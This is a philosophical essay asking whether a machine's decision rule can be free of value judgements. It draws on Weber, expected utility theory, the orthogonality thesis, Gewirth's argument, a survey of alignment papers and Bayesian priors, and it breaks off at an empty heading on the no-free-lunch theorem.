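# Can a machine's decision rule be free of value judgements?

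## What a value-neutral decision rule would be

A decision rule is a procedure that takes information about a case and returns a choice, a classification or an answer. A bank's formula for granting loans and the program behind a chatbot are both decision rules. A value judgement is a claim or choice that treats something as good, bad, better, worse, right or wrong. People often suppose that a machine could follow a decision rule without making value judgements, since it has no sympathies or grudges. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, opens with a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought that computer programs could decide without human bias, while 58% thought that programs would always reflect it.

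In its purest form, a value-neutral machine would follow only reason and its program. Suppose someone asks this machine what it thinks of Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union from the 1920s until 1953 and whose police shot hundreds of thousands of people. The machine could list dates and figures, decline to give an opinion, or ask for a standard, such as economic growth or loss of life, and then apply it. Each reply sounds neutral in a different way, but it isn't obvious that the machine could give any of them without relying on a value judgement.

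### Five things that "neutral" can mean

Someone who calls a decision rule neutral may have any of at least five properties in mind.

1. *Neutral in output*: the answers contain no evaluation. The machine reports that Stalin signed lists of people to execute and doesn't add that this was wicked.
2. *Neutral in design*: no non-epistemic value was a reason for any design choice. A non-epistemic value is a moral, political, social or practical standard, such as fairness, safety or cost.
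3. *Neutral in goal*: the machine has no final goal, meaning nothing that it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
4. *Neutral in treatment*: the rule handles named parties or options alike. Put Churchill's name in place of Stalin's, keep the facts the same, and the answer stays the same.
5. *Neutral in effect*: the use of the rule favours no side.

Suppose a program takes a ruler's name and returns the number of people his government executed. The output is only a number. The program has no goal, since it just looks up entries in a table, and it treats Stalin and Churchill in the same way. But its designer picked executions over steel production or literacy, presumably because killing people matters morally, so the program isn't neutral in design. It probably isn't neutral in effect either, because anyone who uses it to compare rulers will come away with a worse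 view of Stalin than the steel figures would have given. If the program instead returned the words "a criminal" for every ruler, it would still treat them all in the same way, but its output would be purely evaluative.

Showing that a machine is neutral in one of these ways therefore proves little. A developer can show that a chatbot applies the same instructions to every politician without explaining where those instructions came from.

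### Epistemic values and the value-free ideal

Neutrality in design rules out only some values, so it matters which ones. Epistemic values are standards that help in finding the truth. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, gave a well-known list in 1977: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A machine that follows reason needs standards like these, because facts alone don't determine which conclusion to draw beyond them. Johnson calls the hope that facts alone are enough "Dragnet objectivity", a term borrowed from the philosopher Louise Antony that refers to the 1950s television detective who wanted just the facts.

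Epistemic values also conflict with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a researcher fitting a curve to data, who has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler curve. Even a machine designed only to find the truth would need some way of making that trade-off. Philosophers of science tend to consider this harmless because they take both accuracy and simplicity as signs that a theory is true.

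The value-free ideal is the view that only epistemic values should decide which conclusions people draw from evidence. It is narrower than its name. Research runs from choosing a problem, through gathering evidence and accepting a hypothesis, to applying the result, and almost everyone grants that money and politics shape the two ends. The ideal covers the middle. (Heather Douglas, one of its critics, has proposed calling it the "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference ideal", which is more accurate and unlikely to catch on.)

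The value-free ideal concerns what scientists should do. The value-neutrality thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, is the claim that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and assess theories without making non-epistemic value judgements. The ideal can hold even if the thesis is false. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, bias and replicability*, concedes that philosophers of science widely consider the ideal obsolete, but argues that dropping it would legitimise biased methods, and that an ideal can be valid even if nobody can fully live up to it. Kevin Elliott's survey *Values in Science* rejects the ideal but doesn't conclude that every influence of values is acceptable. Sikorski's defence may well work for scientists, but it doesn't help anyone who claims to have built a neutral machine, because that claim requires the thesis to be true.

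### Weber's demand

The classic argument for keeping values out of science comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In the years before the First World War, members of the Verein für Socialpolitik, an association of German economists, disagreed over whether they could defend political aims in the name of their science. Gustav Schmoller led one side, and Weber and Werner Sombart led the other. Weber wrote a paper for a private discussion in 1913 and published a revised version in 1917. Its English title is *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*.

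Weber made what he called an "intrinsically simple" demand that investigators should separate establishing facts from judging whether those facts are satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The facts may include other people's values. For example, a scholar can study what Stalin's followers admired in him, and why, without sharing or condemning that admiration.

Weber's opponents objected that a scholar who picks a topic has already made an evaluation. Weber thought this was a misunderstanding. Scholars choose their problems by what he called value-relevance, meaning that they study what matters to them and to their culture, but they should solve those problems "non-evaluatively". A historian may count Stalin's victims because mass killing matters to her, but she should arrive at the same count as a historian who reveres Stalin.

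This partly defends the designer of the execution table, who has so far only chosen a topic. It doesn't defend a machine that answers "What do you make of Stalin?" with the number. Weber acknowledged that a speaker can push a preference with special force by "letting the facts speak for themselves", and he thought no abuse of the lecture platform was worse. A verdict halfway between those of Stalin's admirers and his accusers wouldn't solve the problem either, because, as Weber wrote, the "middle way" between rival evaluations has no more scientific proof behind it than the extremes do.

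Weber's distinction between evaluations and statements of fact is logical, and doesn't depend on how much people agree about either. He remarked that people might agree that someone is a scoundrel far more readily than specialists agree on how to read a damaged inscription. However many people accept an evaluation, it remains a different kind of claim from a statement of fact, and the methods that establish facts can't establish it.

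He also acknowledged that whether professors should voice their evaluations in class is itself a question of evaluation, which science cannot settle. He wanted them to refrain, for reasons that rest on his view of what a university is for. Similarly, a company that tells its chatbot to keep quiet about dictators has made a value judgement about what chatbots are for, even though the chatbot's output may then be free of evaluation.

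The political philosopher Leo Strauss later attacked Weber's separation of facts from values by arguing that nobody could faithfully describe a concentration camp without speaking of cruelty. Hammersley (2017), who defends Weber, reports that social scientists now widely reject value neutrality and attributes this mostly to misconceptions about what Weber proposed. In his essay, Weber had already answered at least the complaint about choosing a topic.

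### Is a tool neutral?

Engineers also make a neutrality claim, but about objects rather than inquiry. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which is neutral between building a house and crushing a skull. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) states the strong form of the claim, that technological artefacts cannot embody moral values. Its main defender, the philosopher Joseph Pitt, argues that if artefacts contained values, observers could find them there, and that observers can't. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) recounts his favourite case, the Long Island Expressway, which the official Robert Moses supposedly planned to keep buses full of poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Pitt allows that Moses may have had racist intentions, but he sees bricks and pavement in the road, and asks what colour the values are and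 how much they weigh.

The main objection is that bricks and pavement are the wrong level of description. An artefact is something people make for a purpose, and Heyndels argues that nobody can describe it *as* an artefact without mentioning its function and the intention behind it. A list of a gas chamber's pipes and walls leaves out the function that makes it a gas chamber. Biologists and engineers can investigate functions by ordinary methods, and when the function is to kill prisoners, the value is easy to identify.

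This objection seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a decision rule can be neutral. The strong thesis is a claim about all possible artefacts, so a single value-laden one refutes it (value-laden means resting, openly or not, on a non-epistemic value). As Heyndels notes, other artefacts could still be neutral, and a decision rule might be among them. But Pitt's position offers little help to someone trying to build a neutral machine. He holds that all human decisions are value-laden and that any artefact results from a great many of them; he denies only that the artefact contains those values. A machine could therefore be neutral in Pitt's sense and fail the test of neutral design at every step. Unlike a hammer, a decision rule also returns answers about people.

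### In principle, and for what reasons

Johnson distinguishes three readings of the question whether algorithms are value-free. On the least sophisticated reading, the question is whether algorithms are free of any influence from human values. They plainly aren't, because the data record a world that human values have shaped. On the second, the question is whether engineers given such data make value-free design decisions, or whether the pressure for profit influences them. The third is about whether a value-free algorithm is possible in principle, even for a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests. Johnson argues from the nature of induction that it is impossible.

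The in-principle reading is the relevant one for the imagined machine. Its admirers already know that real data are flawed and that real companies want money, but they think better data and better engineers would remove these defects, so examples of biased software won't persuade them. Johnson limits the question to algorithms that replace or supplement human decisions in the real world, setting aside those that run on invented data and affect nobody. A machine that people consult about Stalin falls well within that limit.

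To define a value-neutral decision rule, we also need to know how a value must influence a design choice to make it non-neutral. Zina Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes values as causes from values as reasons. In one example, Keira wants to save money, so she picks the ten cheapest dogs at an animal shelter and lets her son Randall choose among them. He takes the cutest. Keira's frugality helped cause Randall's choice but was not one of his reasons for it.

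Reasons can be motivating or justifying. In Ward's example, Peter becomes a vegetarian because he wants to fit in with his friends, which is his motivating reason. The suffering of animals is a justifying reason for his choice, but it isn't what moved him. Ward adds that a choice can also be value-laden in the sense that it helps or harms something people care about, as when a storm model shapes evacuation orders. This sense is close to the question of whether effects are neutral, although an effect may exist without favouring any side.

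Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, applies Ward's scheme to programs that learn from data and finds that values trivially help cause every design choice. Somebody decided to use such a program on a real problem, for reasons that weren't purely about truth, and every later design choice depends on that decision. This is correct but uninformative about any particular choice. Sterkenburg therefore asks about the engineers' reasons instead, since it is unclear what it would mean for an algorithm to have reasons.

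Justifications matter more than motives to whether a decision rule can be free of value judgements in principle. Suppose an engineer picks the more accurate of two methods because her bonus depends on accuracy. Her motive is money, but the choice has a good epistemic justification, and an engineer with no interest in the bonus could have made it too. Replacing the engineer would remove the motive, but it would not help with a choice that no epistemic standard can justify, because her replacement would lack a justification too. Ward (2021) reached a similar view of inductive risk, which is the chance that a conclusion drawn from evidence is wrong, together with the harm that the error would do. In her view, the claim that such risk brings in values makes most sense as a claim about what scientists need in order to justify their choices.

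A designer could try to avoid value judgements by tossing a coin when epistemic values leave several options open. The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal in a similar way, arguing that a scientist who rolls a die to make an arbitrary choice doesn't obviously commit herself to any particular value. P. D. Magnus replies that the decision to toss the coin is itself practical and value-driven, just as someone who tosses a coin between two restaurants does so because he wants lunch and doesn't want to spend long deciding.

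In Ward's terms, tossing a coin keeps values from motivating the particular option that wins, but the choice has the same effects however the designer made it. The coin avoids justifying the choice by appeal to values only because the designer has stopped offering a justification. Ward thinks it is still an open question whether a choice made by coin inherits the values behind the decision to toss one. Either way, the imagined machine's designers could toss a coin at every gap and build two copies that gave different answers about Stalin, and they would have no reason to offer for trusting one copy over the other.

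## Where the machine's goal comes from

The designers of a neutral machine could toss a coin wherever they found a gap, but a machine that chooses between plans still needs a way to rank them. The standard theory of ranking under uncertainty is expected utility theory. It is a natural place to look for a neutral rule, because it is a mathematical theory meant to describe rational choice for any agent, whatever that agent wants.

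A utility function is a list of numbers that records how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the act makes each of them:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. Under the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

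The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now gives 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so the walker should leave it. An agent therefore needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better.

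### What the theorem proves

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that derives such numbers from preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of prizes with a probability for each. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists four axioms for these preferences. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that, if the agent ranks three lotteries as best, middle and worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

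By the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

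Suppose a dictator prefers an obedient province to an empty one, and an empty one to a rebellious one. We can assign the obedient province a utility of 1 and the rebellious one a utility of 0. We then offer him gambles between those two outcomes until he finds one that is exactly as good as an empty province for certain. If that gamble has a 70% chance of obedience, the empty province has a utility of 0.7. The procedure would work equally well for a ruler who wanted nobody expelled.

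The axioms thus fix the form of an agent's preferences but not their content. The theorem takes preferences as its input, so a designer can't use it to choose them. In *Decision Theory*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, Steele and Stefánsson call this a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

The axioms of expected utility theory are themselves norms, at least when a designer uses them. Economists also use the theory to predict what people do, and it often predicts badly, but that doesn't refute it as an account of what people should do. Someone who calls a preference irrational because it breaks an axiom means that the agent ought not to have it. This judgement is about how preferences should fit together. It is much less substantive than a judgement about killing, and a defender of the machine could reasonably count it as part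 of following reason.

Philosophers dispute whether reason requires all four axioms. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a machine that gives electric shocks, with a dial of 1,000 settings. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and he can never turn it down. Since he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, it seems reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one before. It also seems reasonable for him to prefer no shock to the agony at the top, but together these preferences violate transitivity. Many philosophers also think rationality doesn't require completeness, though according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most decision theorists require that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) covers further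 objections from infinite values, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk, along with the rival theories they have inspired.

So a designer who builds in the axioms takes a side in a dispute about what rationality requires. But she makes a much larger commitment when she fills in the content.

### Scheduling the trains

Suppose a dictatorship asks a program to schedule the trains for a deportation. Plan A takes 100 train-hours, and 40 people die on the way. Plan B takes 120 train-hours, because the trains stop for water, and 5 people die. To keep things simple, assume that the program knows these figures for certain, so that each plan's expected utility is just its utility. The program calculates this as

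$$U = -\text{hours} - w \times \text{deaths}$$

where $w$ is the weight of one death, measured in train-hours. Plan A has a utility of $-100 - 40w$, and plan B has a utility of $-120 - 5w$. Plan B wins only if $35w$ is greater than 20, which means that $w$ must exceed 20/35, or about 0.57.

| Weight of one death ($w$) | Utility of plan A | Utility of plan B | Program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −120 | A |
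| 0.5 | −120 | −122.5 | A |
| 1 | −140 | −125 | B |

At the threshold, the program treats a death as exactly as bad as running one train for 34 minutes. Most people would find even that grotesque, but it is consistent with expected utility theory. So is a $w$ of −1, which would make each death count as a gain. Rescaling the utilities doesn't help, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the ratio between the weights on hours and deaths unchanged.

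Leaving deaths out of a program sets $w$ to 0, because the program then ranks every pair of plans exactly as it would if its author had typed in a zero. This is true even if he took no view about deaths and meant only to write a program about trains. He may not have acted out of contempt for the deportees, and perhaps nobody gave him the figures. But he can't justify the omission on epistemic grounds, because accuracy and simplicity bear on whether 40 people will die, not on how much it matters if they do. Better data would improve the estimates of 40 and 5, but it wouldn't help anyone find the right value of $w$.

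Choosing which options to list is another value judgement. Running no trains takes no hours and kills nobody, so its utility is 0, which is higher than that of both plans unless $w$ is negative. The program recommends a deportation only because the dictatorship has left that option off the list, or because someone has added a large reward for people delivered. Raising $w$ from 0 to 1,000 saves 35 lives, but the program still recommends deporting everyone else.

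The program could leave $w$ unset. It could still reject a plan that took 130 hours and killed 50 people, since that is worse than both A and B on both counts. But it would neither prefer A or B nor be indifferent between them, so its preferences would be incomplete. Orthodox decision theory offers no guidance for such an agent. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think this is a good reason to revise the theory, since people have incomplete preferences all the time. But any revision that left $w$ unset would leave the program with two timetables, and an official or another line of code would have to choose between 40 deaths and 5.

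### A machine that prefers nothing

A designer might try to avoid value judgements by giving every outcome the same utility, $c$. The probabilities of an act's outcomes add up to 1, so every act has an expected utility of $c$ and all acts tie. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, because an agent that is indifferent between all options never contradicts itself.

When acts tie, expected utility theory permits any of them, but the program still has to handle the tie. If it returns the first plan on the list, it chooses A because A comes first alphabetically, and 40 people die. If it picks at random, the expected number of deaths is 22.5. If it does nothing, the trains might stay in the depot, or yesterday's timetable might run again. The tie-breaking rule or the default then determines the outcome in place of the utility function, and anyone who knows the rule and the list can foresee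 that outcome.

This machine is neutral in goal, since it pursues nothing, but I doubt many people would call its utility function free of evaluation, because rating a train full of corpses and an empty train as exactly equal is still rating them. The constant function also gives the machine no reason to tell the truth or look at the evidence, since it rates true and false answers equally too, so even a machine built only to follow reason would have to rank some things above others.

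### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, and that some desire is needed too. Someone who knows that plan B spares 35 people won't choose it for that reason unless he wants those people to live. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On his view, reason can't supply the missing weight, because it can discover facts and work out how to reach a goal but can't set the goal.

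Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if certain moral beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, a highly intelligent machine might never acquire those beliefs, or it might have another desire strong enough to override them. Bostrom even allows that some moral facts may motivate every fully rational agent who understands them, since a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand those facts. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a reply to Bostrom, objects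 that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goal and intelligence. That would follow if planning skill brought moral understanding with it. Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine could have the skill without the understanding. The train scheduler finds good timetables and understands nothing, which at least suggests that this is possible in simple cases.

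Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because a machine with the goal of becoming less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He sets aside goals that refer to the machine's own intelligence and goals too complicated for any machine to use, and claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. For some designs this is trivially true. If programmers write the utility function as a separate part of the program, they can replace it without changing the planning code. The train scheduler is built this way, so if its utility function were reversed, the same search would find the timetable with the most deaths instead of the fewest.

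Many systems have no separate utility function. For these, Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects the thesis would have to believe there is some goal that no efficient algorithm could pursue, that no training or evolutionary pressure could instil, and that no human society could achieve, however rich and determined it was. The claim about human societies seems especially hard to believe. Armstrong's examples of gifted scientists who did evil include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners.

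The orthogonality thesis is only about which machines are possible, and it leaves open whether a machine that plans massacres well is making a mistake. In *The Most Important Question*, Gonzalez points out that "rational" also has a thicker sense. When we call a person rational in this sense, we expect her to see that genocide is a horror. He grants that rational people hardly disagree about genocide, but he thinks we can infer little from this about machines, whose rationality consists in pursuing a given objective efficiently. The admirers of the imagined machine may have meant the thicker sense when they said it would follow reason.

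### What any rational agent must accept

Immanuel Kant thought that reason limits which ends we may pursue. He held that moral requirements follow from the idea of a rational will, so they bind every rational being, whatever it wants. In one of his formulations of these requirements, we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in others, merely as a means. On this view, a planner who handled deportees as freight would be failing as a reasoner even if his arithmetic were accurate.

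The contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must treat some things as worth doing. In her view, these things get their worth from the agent's own reflective endorsement, so the agent must value their own humanity as the source of that worth. Korsgaard adds that reasons are not private, so the agent must also value the humanity of others.

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave the most explicit argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Armstrong reports that András Kornai has proposed it as a starting point for the ethics of AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, Gewirth asks what an agent has to accept from her own point of view to avoid contradicting herself. He doesn't derive rights directly from facts about agents, which would break Hume's Law, the rule that no "ought" follows from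 an "is". We can take the agent to be the dictator who ordered the trains.

1. I act for some purpose.
2. My purpose is good.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I can't achieve my purposes without them.
4. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, so I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. All agents with purposes have this right.

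If the argument works, the dictator can't send the trains without denying something he is committed to. It shows only that every rational agent must *believe* that all agents have these rights, not that they have them. But a machine that counted as a rational agent would have to believe this too, so it would no longer be neutral.

The opening steps rely on modest assumptions. In step 2, "good" means only worth achieving by the agent's own standards, so a burglar can call his burglary good. Well-being includes life, health, food and shelter, and freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. The dictator needs both for almost anything he might want to do.

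The step from 3 to 4 is harder to accept. Pomona College's course handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) sets out the proof. If the dictator denies that others ought to refrain from interfering with him, he accepts that they may interfere, and so that it is permissible for him to lack freedom and well-being. But he has already accepted that he must have them, so he contradicts himself.

The dictator does not contradict himself when he says that he must have freedom and that others may interfere with it, because "must" refers to what he needs and "may" to what others are permitted to do. Similarly, a chess player must keep her queen if she is to win, but her opponent may take it. The dictator could consistently say that he needs his freedom and will fight for it, but that nobody has any rights.

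Steps 5 and 6 are stronger than they look. If the dictator claims that he has a right to freedom only because he is head of state, he must admit that he would lose this right if he lost office, although he would need freedom just as much. If the right is based on need, everyone with the same need must have it too. Gewirth's demand for consistency has force here, but only against someone who has already accepted step 4.

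The usual objection is that generalising a claim about self-interest produces only more claims about self-interest. Each agent has good reason to protect his own freedom, but it doesn't follow that he has reason to protect anyone else's. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (Bauhn, 2024) collects several versions of this objection. R. M. Hare argued that if other people "prudentially ought" to do something, they ought to do it in their own interest, not mine. Christopher McMahon found it mysterious how my need for freedom could give you a reason to help maintain it.

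Gewirth replied that Hare had put "prudentially" in the wrong place. The agent has a self-interested reason for *saying* that others ought to leave him alone, but what he says is not about their interests. The correction is fair, but it leaves the dictator with a demand that others may ignore. He can still send the trains while admitting that his prisoners make the same demand of him, for equally good reasons of their own.

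Bauhn thinks the critics overlook Gewirth's idea of prudence. A prudent agent knows that her purposes may change, so she wants to be able to succeed at whatever she takes up later. She therefore comes to think of herself as a "generic agent", and she must grant every other agent whatever she claims in that role. This explains why she would claim freedom and well-being rather than, say, a personal trainer. I don't think it shows that she must grant the same to others, because wanting to succeed whatever her own purposes turn out to be is different from wanting agents to succeed whoever they are.

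Bauhn's version fits machines especially badly. Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal has reason to keep that goal from changing, since a later version of itself with other goals wouldn't pursue the present one. A scheduler with one permanent goal would have no other future purposes to provide for. It would still need electricity and freedom from interference to do well, but it would need them only for scheduling. It might not even count as an agent in Gewirth's sense, which requires unforced choice.

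The rationalists' best argument is that reasons for belief aren't private. If smoke is a reason for me to think there's a fire, it is a reason for you too. If reasons for action work the same way, the dictator's reason to protect his own life is also a reason for others to protect it, and their reasons to protect their own lives are reasons for him to protect them. A follower of Hume will answer that the rationalists still have to prove that reasons for action do work this way. The rationalists also disagree among themselves about what reason requires. Deryck Beyleveld notes that Kant's principle generally forbids an agent to damage the conditions of her own agency, whereas Gewirth's allows it unless doing so would disproportionately harm other agents against their will.

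In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that a generally capable AI can't be good unless it makes moral judgements of its own, because a machine with a fixed reward can't ask whether that reward is worth pursuing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that learn people's preferences and try to satisfy them, but Sparks objects that whole societies have preferred to keep some people subservient because of their race or sex. He wants machines that can ask whether pursuing any given goal would be right, though he admits that it isn't at all clear how to build them.

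A machine that reasoned its way to its values would still have to start with some evaluations and a method of revising them, and both would come from its design or training. If machines with very different starting points all reasoned their way to condemning massacres, that would be some evidence for moral rationalism. If they reached very different conclusions, their starting points would seem to have determined the outcome.

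### The dilemma

The idea of a neutral machine is hard to defend whether or not reason alone can yield moral judgements. If Kant, Korsgaard or Gewirth is right that it can, a machine that reasons far enough will conclude that a mass murderer wronged his victims. It will condemn Stalin when asked about him, unless someone has programmed it to withhold that judgement. If Hume is right that reason alone can't yield moral judgements, the machine's ends come from its program, including the weights, the list of options, the tie-breaking rule and whatever training shaped them.

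Either the machine's output or its design would fail to be neutral, depending on who is right. If the rationalists are right, the design might be neutral, since the engineers would have added no moral view of their own, but the output would contain value judgements. If Hume is right, the machine might print only timetables and its output would look neutral, but its design would not be neutral, because no epistemic reason could justify the choice of $w$.

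An intermediate view makes neutrality harder to defend. Reason might show that massacres are wrong but not how many train-hours a life is worth, in which case the machine would reach some moral judgements by its own reasoning and take others from its programmers. Moral scepticism doesn't make the decision rule neutral either. If no moral judgement is true, reason can't supply $w$, but a scheduler still needs a value for it.

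An obvious way to avoid building value judgements into a machine is to have it only predict. It could forecast 40 deaths under plan A and 5 under plan B, and leave the choice to someone else. Armstrong uses such a machine to argue for the orthogonality thesis. He imagines an enormously powerful computer that only makes predictions, and points out that an obedient agent with any measurable goal could use it as an adviser.

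### What alignment researchers assume

People who build AI systems that act or give opinions can't leave the choice open in this way. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values, so one would expect to learn from it whose values they use. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* to find out what theory of value underlies them.

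The researchers began with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. At least two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences were used as a stand-in for values in 82%, while 9% based values on principles. The method in 87% involved utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

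In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people's preferences stand in for values. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developers fit a reward function to these choices and then train the model to score highly on it. If raters compared timetables in the train example, a choice of plan B over plan A would imply that $w$ is above 0.57, and further comparisons would narrow it down. The developers would never have to choose a value for $w$ themselves, because it would come from the raters, and so from whoever hired them and wrote their instructions. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters.

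A 2018 paper in the sample claimed that its approach was agnostic about ethical paradigms and users' preferences, as long as the developers could supply enough feedback. This is true in the same way that the train scheduler is agnostic about $w$. The method works with any value, but somebody has to provide one. A 2022 paper on training GPT-3, an early language model, acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than with any broader notion of human values.

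The percentages are rough. The paper reports that annotators agreed about 85% of the time overall, but they agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and 54% on whether it recognised one basic value or several. The sample also leans towards work on human feedback, because most of the papers it started from were on that subject. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into such methods, which makes the 87% less surprising.

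They also argue that optimising preferences commits researchers to believing that values are individual, unchanging and all of one kind. Expected utility theory requires less than that. Preferences needn't be selfish, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the scheduler's utility function combines things as different as train-hours and deaths. But the theory does need a rate of exchange between them, and most of these papers don't say whose rate it should be.

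## What a machine must assume to learn from data

A machine that only predicts doesn't need a weight for deaths, but it does need a way to generalize from the cases it has seen to the ones it hasn't. Suppose a dictator's secret police filed thousands of reports of executions, and officers may have invented some of them to meet a quota. Historians check four reports against independent records and find that three are true. The rest, which nobody can check, could all be true, all be false, or be true only if filed on a Tuesday. The four results are consistent with each of these possibilities.

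Philosophers call this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Any finite set of data fits more than one general conclusion, so a learner needs an inductive assumption, one the data do not supply, to go from observed cases to new ones. Checking more reports would rule out only some of the conclusions. Helen Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, adds that data and hypotheses are often about different things. Physicists record signals in a detector, but their theory is about particles. An archive contains signatures and dates, but a historian may want to know what the signer intended.

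### Bayes's rule needs a starting point

The best-known general method of learning from evidence is Bayes's rule. It tells a learner who receives evidence $E$ to replace her old probability for a hypothesis $H$ with her probability for $H$ given $E$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(H) = p(H \mid E) = \frac{p(E \mid H)\,p(H)}{p(E)}$$

The first equality is a recommendation about how to learn, while the second is a theorem of probability. The formula gives no answer without the prior $p(H)$, the probability that the learner gave $H$ before she saw the evidence.

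In the archive, each hypothesis is a possible value of $\theta$, the share of reports that are true. If the four reports are independent of each other, the probability of finding three true ones and a false one, in a given order, is $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. Suppose one historian starts with a uniform prior, which treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Statisticians call it Beta(1,1). Her estimate of the share is then

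$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

A second historian has worked in other police archives, where about half of such reports were true. She uses Beta(10,10), a prior that peaks at one half. With a Beta($a$,$b$) prior, the estimate after $s$ true reports and $f$ false ones is $(a+s)/(a+b+s+f)$, so $a$ and $b$ work like counts of true and false reports she had already seen. Her estimate from the same four reports is 13/24, or about 0.54, and both historians have calculated correctly.

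If they could check 400 reports and found 300 true, their estimates would be 0.749 and 0.738, and the difference would hardly matter. This convergence is one of the main arguments for Bayes's rule, but it doesn't help historians who have only four reports. It also depends on both historians' assumption that the reports they can check are like the ones they can't. If the police burned the reports they had invented, both estimates will be too high, however many reports survive.

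### No prior assumes nothing

The probabilities that a uniform prior gives depend on which quantity it is uniform over, even though it seems neutral because it favours no value of that quantity over any other. Suppose a machine is told only that a square has a side between 0 and 2 metres long. If its prior is uniform over length, the probability that the side is at most 1 metre is 1/2. But the same information implies that the area is between 0 and 4 square metres, and the side is at most 1 metre exactly when the area is at most 1 square metre. If the prior is uniform over area, the probability is therefore 1/4.

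The machine has the same information about the square in both calculations, so an instruction to assume nothing doesn't determine which one it should use. The same problem arises with the archive, because a prior that is uniform over the share of true reports isn't uniform over the chance that two reports picked at random are both true, which is the square of that share.

According to Sterkenburg, philosophers now generally accept that there are no neutral or universal priors. Some narrow the choice of prior by imposing symmetries, such as treating the order of the reports as irrelevant. But a symmetry is also an assumption about the archive, and this one would be false if the police became more honest over time. Rudolf Carnap hoped that logic alone could fix how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, but even in his account the strength of support depended on the choice of a logical language,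 which he considered a practical matter.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

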